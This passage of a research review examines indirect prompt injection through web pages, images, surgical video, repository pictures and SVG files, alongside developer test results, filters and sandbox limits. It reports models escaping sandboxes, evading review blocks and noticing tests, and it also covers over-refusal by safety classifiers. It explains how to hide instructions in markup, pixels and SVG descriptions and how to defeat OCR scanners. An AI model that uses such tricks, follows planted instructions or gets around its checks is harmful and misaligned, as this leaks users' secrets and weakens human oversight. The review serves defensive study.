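The last column below divides the share of trials in which the model complied by the share that produced a usable answer:

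| Format | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer | Followed it, among usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The failures happened because HTML and raw responses were often too long for the model. These failures make the formats look safer than they are, but not by enough to explain the difference from plain text. Correcting for them is imperfect because small models failed most often on long inputs and were also the most likely to comply.

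The three small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the instruction in 4.2% of trials. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, did so in 5 of 800 trials (0.6%). Size doesn't fully explain these rates, since medium-sized open models also complied in 0.6% of trials and large ones in 1.2%.

These averages partly hide the effect of the format. On plain text, the small models complied 8.0% of the time and the other groups between 2.4% and 3.4%. Nearly all of the closed models' five cases of compliance came from the 200 plain-text trials. An organisation that gives a closed model pages flattened to plain text should therefore expect a rate closer to 2.5% than 0.6% on instructions like these.

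Closed models also pointed out the instruction most often, in 25.1% of trials, compared with 4.8% for small models. In six cases, a model identified the instruction as an attack and followed it anyway, for example by warning about the page's content but still returning the requested output. Better recognition alone would not have prevented compliance in these cases.

### Why markup may help

In HTML, the markup shows where an instruction sits in the page. It may be in a comment, a field meant for search engines, or an element whose styling makes it invisible. Models see a great deal of HTML in training, so they may have learned that text in such places is part of the page and doesn't come from the user. Stripping the tags removes these clues but keeps the text of hidden elements, so a hidden instruction then reads like any other sentence on the page, as happens when software flattens a PDF.

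The comparison between plain text and HTML supports this explanation fairly well. The plain text came from the HTML, so the HTML contained every instruction in the plain text. It must also have contained some that the plain text lacked, because removing the tags normally removes comments and metadata too. The models still followed fewer instructions when they received the HTML.

This also means the 3.9% for plain text probably understates how often models follow the instructions they receive. Khodayari and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 instructions remained after the conversion. If only half did, the models followed 7.8% of those they received.

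The snapshot result is harder to interpret for the same reason. A snapshot describes the displayed page, so it may leave out many of the hidden instructions. Models would then comply less often because they never received those instructions, even if the snapshot's structure didn't help them recognise instructions.

Length is another possible explanation. HTML is much longer than the text it contains, so the instruction makes up a smaller part of the input and may have less influence. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the markup. A further test could separate them by adding harmless filler to the plain text until it is as long as the HTML. Researchers used filler in a similar way to check the effect of a blank image.

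Some models follow instructions hidden in a web page's HTML. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, hid their own instructions in 140 test pages and gave two open models both the full HTML and the visible text of each page. Llama 4 Scout followed the hidden instruction on 41 pages (29%) and Gemma 9B on 22 (16%). The instructions they followed were all in metadata, comments, transparent text and scripts, rather than in the other four hiding places, which included image descriptions and labels for screen readers.

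These rates are many times higher than the 1.1% for HTML in the larger experiment, but the models and at least some of the wording were different. In the one example that Verma and Yadav describe in detail, the hidden text asked for the summary in the style of a pirate, which a model can do while still giving the user a summary. Nearly all the instructions in the survey tried to replace the task, which makes the conflict with the user's request much more obvious. Similarly, hidden instructions in scientific papers raised scores more when they fitted the reviewer's request than when they told the model to ignore it.

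### Agents, determined attackers and pictures

A bad summary is usually less serious than a bad action. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint says that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk, and that the possible harm grows with what the AI is allowed to do. Khodayari and colleagues did not test agents, which can also click, send messages or make payments. An agent's other safeguards might stop a planted instruction, but a long task gives the agent more opportunities to follow one. Developers' own tests of browser agents measure more directly whether agents follow planted instructions.

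The instructions in the survey were also weak attacks. The people who wrote them had mostly copied fixed phrases, and nothing suggests that they had tested them on the 13 models. Collu and colleagues needed much trial and error to write hidden text that reliably raised GPT-4o's review scores, and a strongly motivated attacker could put the same effort into a web page. The 3.9% is therefore an estimate for the instructions that the survey found, not for the best instruction that somebody could write.

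The rarity of these instructions is only partly reassuring, because attackers can steer models towards them. If one address in 124,000 contains planted instructions and models follow them 3.9% of the time, a model summarising random pages as plain text would follow one roughly once in 3 million pages. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their pages. One page posed as software documentation to run a payment scam.

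Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found try to override the model's task, and suggest that defences should look for override commands first. But many of the phrases they searched for were override commands, so the method was bound to find mostly those. It would miss a politely worded request like Riedl's, as well as many instructions in other languages or in disguised text. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages that require a login, and a site can show an instruction only to AI agents while giving the archive's crawler an ordinary page. For these reasons, the researchers describe their count as a lower bound.

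A keyword search of text also can't find words that exist only as pixels. On the page selling glasses, Unit 42 found a script that drew one of the instructions as an image in the browser, which OCR software could still read. A model that works from screenshots would receive such words, but the survey doesn't show how common they are.

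## Instructions inside medical images, repository pictures and SVG files

In tests on medical images, writing in the picture made VLMs miss tumours and bleeding that they otherwise detected. Injected text was about as harmful, so these models had little protection against text that could carry over to pictures. Two demonstrations on software projects suggest that pictures can get past defences that catch a typed command, but neither provides a good comparison with text. SVG files can hold words in several ways, none of which these experiments tested.

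### Goodside's white square

In October 2023, Riley Goodside gave GPT-4 what looked like a blank white square and asked what it said. GPT-4 replied that it didn't know, then mentioned a 10% discount at Sephora, a chain of cosmetics shops. Willison says the square contained an instruction in off-white letters. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* likens the lettering to a watermark and describes another early user, Daniel Feldman, trying something similar on a résumé.

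Riedl had used white text on his web page earlier that year, but a text filter could find it in the HTML. Goodside's words were pixels, so a text extractor would have missed them, as would a person looking at the square. OCR might have detected them, since Murray's OCR software could read near-white letters that people would miss.

Goodside uploaded the image himself, so GPT-4 could have taken the words in it as his own. The example shows that a VLM could read and follow text that its user couldn't see, but it doesn't show how often this happened.

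Hidden instructions matter more when a model can act. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes a later report by the security team at Brave, a browser company, on such instructions in screenshots that AI browsers read. Brave warns that if a user is signed in to a bank or e-mail account, asking the browser to summarise a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money or private data.

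### Tumours that went unreported

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, measured how such instructions affect medical answers. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers that looked highly suspicious, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, skin photography, endoscopy and stained tissue samples. They asked each model to describe the image and added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. Refusal training offers little protection here, because calling an organ healthy is harmless in itself and often true.

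In some trials, the researchers typed the instruction into the request. In others, they wrote it in the image, using large clear letters, faint letters or tiny ones. In a third group of trials, they wrote it in an earlier image in the same conversation.

They included only models that could identify the organ at least half the time. They had to leave out Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards blocked radiology images. A physician judged whether each answer missed the tumour:

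| Model | Tumours missed without the instruction | Tumours missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The last column combines all the ways of inserting the instruction. Clusmann and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the increase in missed tumours, which is 67 percentage points for GPT-4o. This excludes tumours that the model would probably have missed anyway. All four models missed many tumours even without the inserted instruction, so none of them read scans reliably.

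The physician counted an answer as harmless if it stated that the model had ignored the abnormality as instructed. That makes sense for measuring danger to patients, since a doctor would notice such a statement. But this means the models may have followed the instruction more often than the table suggests.

GPT-4o and Reka Core did about as badly with faint or tiny writing as with large, clear writing. The Claude models did better when the writing was faint, probably because they couldn't read some of the letters. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of the tumours with faint writing and 69% with clear writing, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% with faint writing and 58% with clear. But Claude 3 Opus missed 35% with no instruction at all, well above the 14%, which suggests that the rates vary a lot in a sample this small.

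Typed instructions also did harm in most cases, though less with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the typed instructions were part of the user's own message, as in Keuper's experiment with AI reviewers, so these trials don't show whether the models would have ignored the same words in a document. Instructions in an earlier image did less harm than the other kinds.

### Attempts to protect the models

Clusmann and colleagues tried two defences, separately and together. The first was a sentence reminding the model to observe the highest ethical standards. The second was another copy of the model, which looked for malicious content in the image and either repeated the first answer or gave its own. Neither defence worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The second copy had to examine the same image, so it received the instruction too.

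The ethical reminder did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reported no abnormality after 15 of 54 attacks (27.8%), down from 35 (64.8%) without the reminder. Clusmann and colleagues take this as a sign of better alignment training at Anthropic, but one model's response to one sentence is weak evidence for that. Because every image in the study showed a tumour, the reminder may simply have made the model more likely to report one. Testing the reminder on images of healthy organs would have shown whether it also increased false alarms.

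The researchers also recommend that a human expert check critical decisions. This would help against faint writing only if the expert examined the scan independently, because someone who read only the model's report would have no reason to suspect that it had left out a tumour.

### False findings in surgical video

A follow-up in July 2026 tested other models on video. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, used 100 clips and eight tasks, such as detecting bleeding, finding polyps and spotting a needle left in the patient. Two of the researchers had also worked on the cancer study. They compared injections in text with injections written over the video:

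| Model | Accuracy with no injection | Injection in text | Writing at the start of the clip only | Writing throughout the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |

The four models' average accuracy fell from 72% to 28%, both with injections in text and with writing that stayed on the screen. The text injections should have done much less damage if training on text had protected these models but failed to carry over to pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted both best, and it sometimes warned that writing on the video didn't match the scene. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

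In a closer study of bleeding, Zhang and colleagues added false findings to clips as on-screen text. When they labeled ten clips without bleeding as showing it, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%, so it nearly always gave the answer on the screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 90% to 67%. When they labeled ten clips with bleeding as showing none, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 77%.

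Instruction-source training may not do much about false findings, just as it does little about hidden keywords in a résumé, because a model that correctly treats all writing in a video as information can still accept it as true. The model also has to compare the writing with what the rest of the picture shows.

The researchers then tested a less conspicuous version of the false finding, made to look like the device information on surgical screens. Gemini 2.5 Pro still classified 93% of the bleeding clips correctly, while o4-mini-high classified only 50% correctly, the same as with the conspicuous version. With ten clips, a few answers make a large difference to these rates.

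Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The injected text made these intermediate answers worse too, especially those about flow and quantity. They conclude that the injection disrupts the model's perception and doesn't merely override its final decision. But the model may instead have accepted the false finding early and then given intermediate answers that fitted it, since what a model writes about a scene doesn't reliably show what it detected. Under attack, the extra steps raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL's verdicts from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

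### The picture in the repository

A repository holds the files of a software project. Developers increasingly use coding agents, which are models that can read and edit those files and run commands. In July 2026, two researchers demonstrated Ghostcommit, an attack on these agents. Digital Trends' *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* identifies the researchers as Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga.

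Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes an attack that begins when an outsider opens a pull request, a proposed change to a project that people and automated tools review before anyone adds it to the main version. The change includes a picture containing the harmful instruction and a text file of project conventions that refers to the picture. The text looks ordinary, and reviewers may skip the picture. Later, when a developer gives a coding agent an unrelated task, the agent reads the conventions, opens the picture and follows the instruction.

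The researchers tried to make the agent leak secrets, such as the passwords and access keys that developers keep in a project's settings. According to Malwarebytes, the same Claude model leaked them under two coding tools and refused under a third. A coding tool provides the model's standing instructions and controls what the model can open and do, and any of these could explain the difference. A test of a model in one tool is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

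Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that two automated reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, immediately flagged a pull request that openly contained the command to leak secrets. The picture version, which the reviewers missed, also split the attack between two files and made the visible part look like routine project work. A closer comparison would keep the split and the wording but put the second part in a text file. If the reviewers caught that version, the picture would be what got the attack past them.

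Even then, the result would reveal little about what the reviewing models had learned, because a tool that never opens the picture can't recognise the instruction in it, however well its model has been trained. The coding agent's behaviour is more informative because the agent did read the picture. But it had a reason to trust the picture, because the conventions file referred to it and developers write such files for agents to follow. The *Model Spec* lets a user give documentation such authority. The agent would have had to work out that permission to follow a project's conventions doesn't extend to leaking the project's secrets.

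People have also planted commands for coding agents in real repositories. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for text that is hidden from people but addressed to AI, and identified 43 attacks. To test whether the attacks could work, the researchers gave five models the text of each one, along with imitation tools that recorded what the model tried to do without doing it. They ran each attack with and without its HTML comments, because a platform can filter what reaches an agent by removing comments. Removing comments would not remove words inside a picture. The experiment used only text, so it doesn't show how often commands in pictures occur or succeed.

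### A security company's claim

Also in July 2026, DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security products, announced a similar attack called InkJect. The company says that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were susceptible. The attacker puts an instruction in an image in a public repository, and a developer then asks a model to build something based on that repository. In one test, the developer asked for a simple information page for a website, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use, without telling the developer.

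DeepKeep's chief technology officer says the company manipulated models that "would explicitly flag and refuse a text-based attack" by putting the instruction in an image. If true, this would show that protection against text attacks failed to carry over to images in models much newer than those in the medical studies. But the announcement gives no figures for the text version and no success rates for the images, except that the rates varied between models, so the image attacks may have worked rarely or most of the time.

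In its announcement, DeepKeep also overstates how new the attack is. It says this kind of attack has received little attention beyond a single academic paper, but the cancer study had appeared more than a year earlier and Goodside had shown the basic trick in 2023. DeepKeep says it reported the vulnerability to OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't say how they responded.

DeepKeep reported that distorting the lettering could defeat OCR-based scanners while the VLM could still read it. This is plausible, because a VLM can use context to work out an unclear word. If DeepKeep is right, an organisation that runs OCR on every image and filters the result could still miss instructions that reach the model. Checking the images with a VLM would catch more of them, but would expose the checking model to the instructions, as happened in the cancer study.

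### A price label in SVG

The pictures discussed so far store a grid of coloured pixels. An SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) file instead lists shapes for software to draw, written in markup like the HTML of a web page. A simple logo might be a circle, a rectangle and a line of text, each with a position and a colour. The file appears as a picture in a browser and as this list in a text editor.

Suppose a furniture shop wants an SVG price label with a drawing of a chair and the words "Oak chair, £45". There are several ways to include the words:

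- **Text.** The file contains `<text>Oak chair, £45</text>`, along with a position and a font. The browser draws the letters from the font.
- **Shapes.** The file contains the outline of each letter as a series of coordinates. Designers often convert lettering this way so that it looks the same on a computer without the right font.
- **Description.** The file contains the words in a field that the browser does not draw. The field exists so that software such as a screen reader can describe the picture to a blind person. The label then displays only the chair.

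The first two versions can look identical on the screen, but different readers receive different things:

| Who or what reads the label | Words stored as text | Words drawn as shapes | Words in a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or model reading the source | The words | Coordinates, with no letters | The words |
| A text extractor | The words | Nothing | The words, if it collects descriptions |
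| A person viewing the label | The words | The words | Only the chair |
| OCR or a VLM that receives an image of the label | The words, if legible | The words, if legible | Only the chair |

A text-only reviewer would miss an instruction drawn as shapes, and a person looking at the label would miss one written in the description. A model that receives the source could in principle work out the letters from their coordinates, but this is much harder than reading them. A VLM can read the shapes once software draws the file and passes it the resulting image.

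How the application handles the file therefore matters as much as what is in it. A vision encoder works on pixels, so software has to draw an SVG before the encoder can process it. An application that draws the SVG and discards the source protects the model from hidden descriptions but not from visible writing. A coding agent is more likely to read the source, since SVG files are often part of a project's code. If the agent can also open the drawn picture, the words can reach it in all three versions.

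A filter can't treat any of these features as suspicious in itself, because lettering drawn as shapes is common in logos and descriptions make pictures accessible. Murray's comparison of extracted text with OCR would expose the description if the extractor collects it, but would miss the shapes, as it would miss the note in the invoice's logo. Some image files can display differently in different viewers. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) used such files to mislead each of five AI agents in at least 95% of trials.

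None of the experiments described here compared these versions of an SVG under controlled conditions, so the table shows what each reader can receive, not what a model would do with it. The closest evidence on descriptions is from Verma and Yadav's tests with web pages, where two open models followed none of the instructions in image descriptions or screen-reader labels. SVG descriptions serve the same purpose, but a result from two models may not generalize.

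A controlled test could replace the price on the label with a harmless instruction, such as one to end the answer with a particular word. The researcher would make the three versions from the same drawing and give each model every version as source, as extracted text and as a picture, along with a plain text file of the same words for comparison. As with the invoice, the test would also need a transcription check and a copy of the label without the instruction.

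## What developers train for and report

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore planted commands, and their 2026 models do much better in published tests than earlier ones. Most of the published figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers release with new models. But the figures rarely separate text from pictures, so a good score doesn't show whether words in a picture can get past protection that would stop the same words in text.

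### The rule and the training

OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives images, attachments and tool outputs no authority by default, so the model should follow neither the white note on the furniture supplier's invoice nor the note in its logo.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule that Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take them into account but not simply carry them out.

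OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company trains its flagship model to apply the *Model Spec*. The model trains on a large and varied set of examples of how the spec's principles apply, and learns to identify and resist prompt injections. OpenAI also trains it against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. The training rewards Astra for completing legitimate tasks as well as for resisting attacks. OpenAI doesn't mention commands drawn in images when it describes this training.

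Publishing a rule does not show that a model follows it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, after publishing the rule on tool outputs, but Sol often broke that rule in one test. The researchers gave an agent a browsing task with no internet connection and let it find a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure does not represent ordinary use.

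### Harmful requests with an image

OpenAI also tested Astra on forbidden requests that combine text and images, and measured how often the response was safe. Astra generally did better than Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This test is useful for tracking progress between models, but it can't show how well refusal carries over from text to images without typed versions of the same requests and a blank-image control. A model could also score well by reacting only to the typed half of each request.

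OpenAI's jailbreak tests are more demanding. For one, automated attackers wrote a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of them, depending on the category, while Sol refused between 5.8% and 59.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so at least some of Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI reports no similar test with images.

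Resistance can also decline in a later version. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after finding "regressions in jailbreak resistance". So a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

### Planted commands

Developers test resistance to indirect prompt injection separately, mostly with agents that browse, use software or read e-mail. Some tests use a fixed set of attacks, while others use an adaptive attacker, which changes its attack in response to what the model does and is usually harder to resist.

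The table compares the refusal test with several injection tests. Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models. Dots are always-on agents that OpenAI built on Astra. "Safeguards" means protections outside the model, such as filters.

| Model and test | Separate text and image scores | Adaptive attacker | Safeguards active | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, harmful requests with images | No, each request combines them | Unreported | Unreported | Generally safer than GPT-5.6 Sol |
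| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red injections | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported | 0.21% succeeded, against 3.77% for Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan injections | Unreported | No, 1,810 selected attacks | Yes | 8.5% succeeded within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for Sol |
| Dots, one e-mail refined repeatedly | Unreported | Yes | Unreported | None of 2,638 attempts succeeded |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | No, one combined rate | Yes | Tested with and without | 1.4% succeeded with new safeguards, 8.0% without any |
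| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | No, results by type of task | Yes | Tested with and without | 57.1% succeeded within 200 attempts with safeguards, 78.6% without |

The results can't be ranked against each other because the tests use different attacks and count success differently. Some of the gap between the two Astra injection rates may come from how they were counted, since one is an average per query and the other, 8.5%, covers up to 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent, 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt.

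The Opus 4.6 results come closest to a comparison between text and pictures. VentureBeat reports that attacks in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded on a graphical interface without safeguards. Models often work from screenshots when they operate such an interface, but the two settings also differ in the task and in what the agent can do, so the results don't show whether pictures made the attacks more successful.

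More recent Claude models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in this area, across coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

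Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test included. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so they measure the model itself. But the company warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A model can therefore become better at resisting planted commands while becoming worse at refusing harmful requests.

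Small models may be improving too. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. Such progress would matter for web pages because small models followed planted instructions most often in Khodayari and colleagues' survey.

In OpenAI's tests of dots, human testers posed as co-workers, shopping sites and other agents, and tried to make dots leak data or exceed their instructions. OpenAI says dots resisted attacks in attachments and hidden instructions, but it gives no success rate and doesn't say whether the attachments contained pictures. The testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for approval. Updated instructions fixed these weaknesses in the scenarios OpenAI retested.

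Google reports the safety performance of its Gemini models in model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one, updated on 13 October 2026, for Gemini 4 Argon, a new flagship model. Describing its methods more generally, Google (2026) says that it trains models to follow its content policies and adds filters and extra system instructions.

All of these tests may overstate how well models behave in ordinary use if the models can tell they are being tested. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says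 this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. A model that suspects a test might be more careful than usual with a planted command, but neither company reports measuring this.

### One hundred attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still add up to a high risk, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

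P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that resists 99% of attacks would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). At Astra's rate of 0.21%, the chance would be about 19% for 100 attempts and 65% for 500.

Real attempts are not independent. Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, and repeated attempts on a difficult task may all fail for the same reason. The same 1% average can therefore lead to very different results:

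| How the 1% average arises | At least one success in 100 attempts on the same task |
|---|---|
| Each attempt has a 1% chance on every task | 63% |
| Each attempt has a 10% chance on one task in ten, and none on the others | 10% |
| Every attempt succeeds on one task in a hundred, and none on the others | 1% |

The last column shows averages over all tasks. In the last row, more attempts on the same task don't help the attacker, but an attacker who can choose among tasks will look for one where the attack always works.

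The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show this kind of variation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the formula would give 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The prediction is fairly close at ten attempts but much too high at 100, which suggests that some scenarios were far harder to attack than others. (The 63% here has nothing to do with the 63% in the worked example.)

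An adaptive attacker can raise the success rate by learning from each failure, and defenders can respond by blocking an account or removing a page. If 100 people open the same malicious page with the same assistant, their results are likely to be similar, so the attack may fail for nearly everyone or work on many of them.

The 1.4% from Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.5 is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. The attacker had 100 attempts per environment, so the share of environments in which it succeeded at least once could be considerably higher.

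A test in which no attack succeeds still leaves some uncertainty about the true success rate. If that rate were 2.3% for Opus 5 in browser scenarios, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 129 independent scenarios. OpenAI's 2,638 failed attempts against dots came from 100 chains of related e-mails, so they provide less evidence than 2,638 unrelated attacks would.

### Filters that inspect images

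A filter outside the model can block some attacks before the model responds. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images, describes running OCR on images and checking the resulting text with a moderation system. This lets a text filter check written requests in pictures, but it can't detect harmful images that contain no text.

Newer filters inspect the image directly. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes ShieldGemma 2, a classifier that Google recommends as an input filter for vision-language models. An application gives it an image and a policy definition, and the classifier returns the probability that the image violates the policy. The application can then block images that score above a chosen threshold.

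Such a filter can catch a plainly harmful picture, but it would probably miss the danger in the rooftop example. It would also be unlikely to block the note in the invoice's logo, because a request to end a summary with "thank you" doesn't violate any content policy.

OpenAI also uses filters that monitor a model's activations while it generates a response. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the response while another check examines it. In principle, this could work on harm from any medium, because the same network processes both images and text. But images can shift a model's activations, so a filter that was trained only on text might miss the same harm in an image. OpenAI doesn't report separate results for images.

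Anthropic's browser test shows how much outside safeguards can add:

| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The earlier safeguards made little difference, while the new ones prevented at least four-fifths of the successful attacks on each model. Even Haiku did better with the new safeguards than Opus did without them. However, the chart doesn't separate attacks in images from attacks in text, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards work on images. Relying on such safeguards alone is risky, because attackers who had 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 still succeeded more than half the time with safeguards active.

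Filters can also cause over-refusal that tests of the model alone won't detect. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, although Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust. If they are, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary. These classifiers cover cybersecurity and biology, but developers face the same trade-off between missed attacks and unnecessary blocks when they set the threshold for an image filter.

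### Limits on what an agent can do

A developer can also limit the damage from a successful attack. An assistant that can read an invoice but has no access to the company's bank account can't pay a fraudulent supplier, even if the invoice contains instructions to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* lists two such limits for a coding agent: a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach, and network access that users can configure. Both are separate from the model's safety training.

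Another option is to require the user's approval before certain actions. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that tells them when to stop and ask, for example before making a purchase or sending some kinds of message. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The table shows how often the agents caused unintended outcomes, without and with the policy:

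| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |

The policy helped Sol a lot, especially with transactions. It helped Astra less, partly because Astra made fewer mistakes to begin with, and it did not reduce data leaks. A purchase is an obvious point to ask for approval, but an agent may leak data without recognising that it should ask. These tests mostly measure how careful an agent is with a confusing task, so they don't show how often the policy would stop a planted command.

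The confirmation policy also depends on the model following instructions, so an injection that gets the model to ignore them could make it skip the request for approval. A limit in the surrounding software doesn't have this weakness. For example, OpenAI's Auto-review uses a second model to check certain commands that would run outside the sandbox, and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In a test that began just after such a block, Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, while Astra never did.

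Software limits work only if they are secure. Otherwise, protection depends on whether the model exploits their weaknesses. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks were impossible without escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

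A secure limit on what a model can do works the same way whether a command arrives as text, in a picture or in an SVG file, so it can protect against attacks that the model and its filters fail to recognise. But it can't protect the content of the model's answers. The models that missed tumours because of writing in a scan needed no special permissions to produce a harmful false report.
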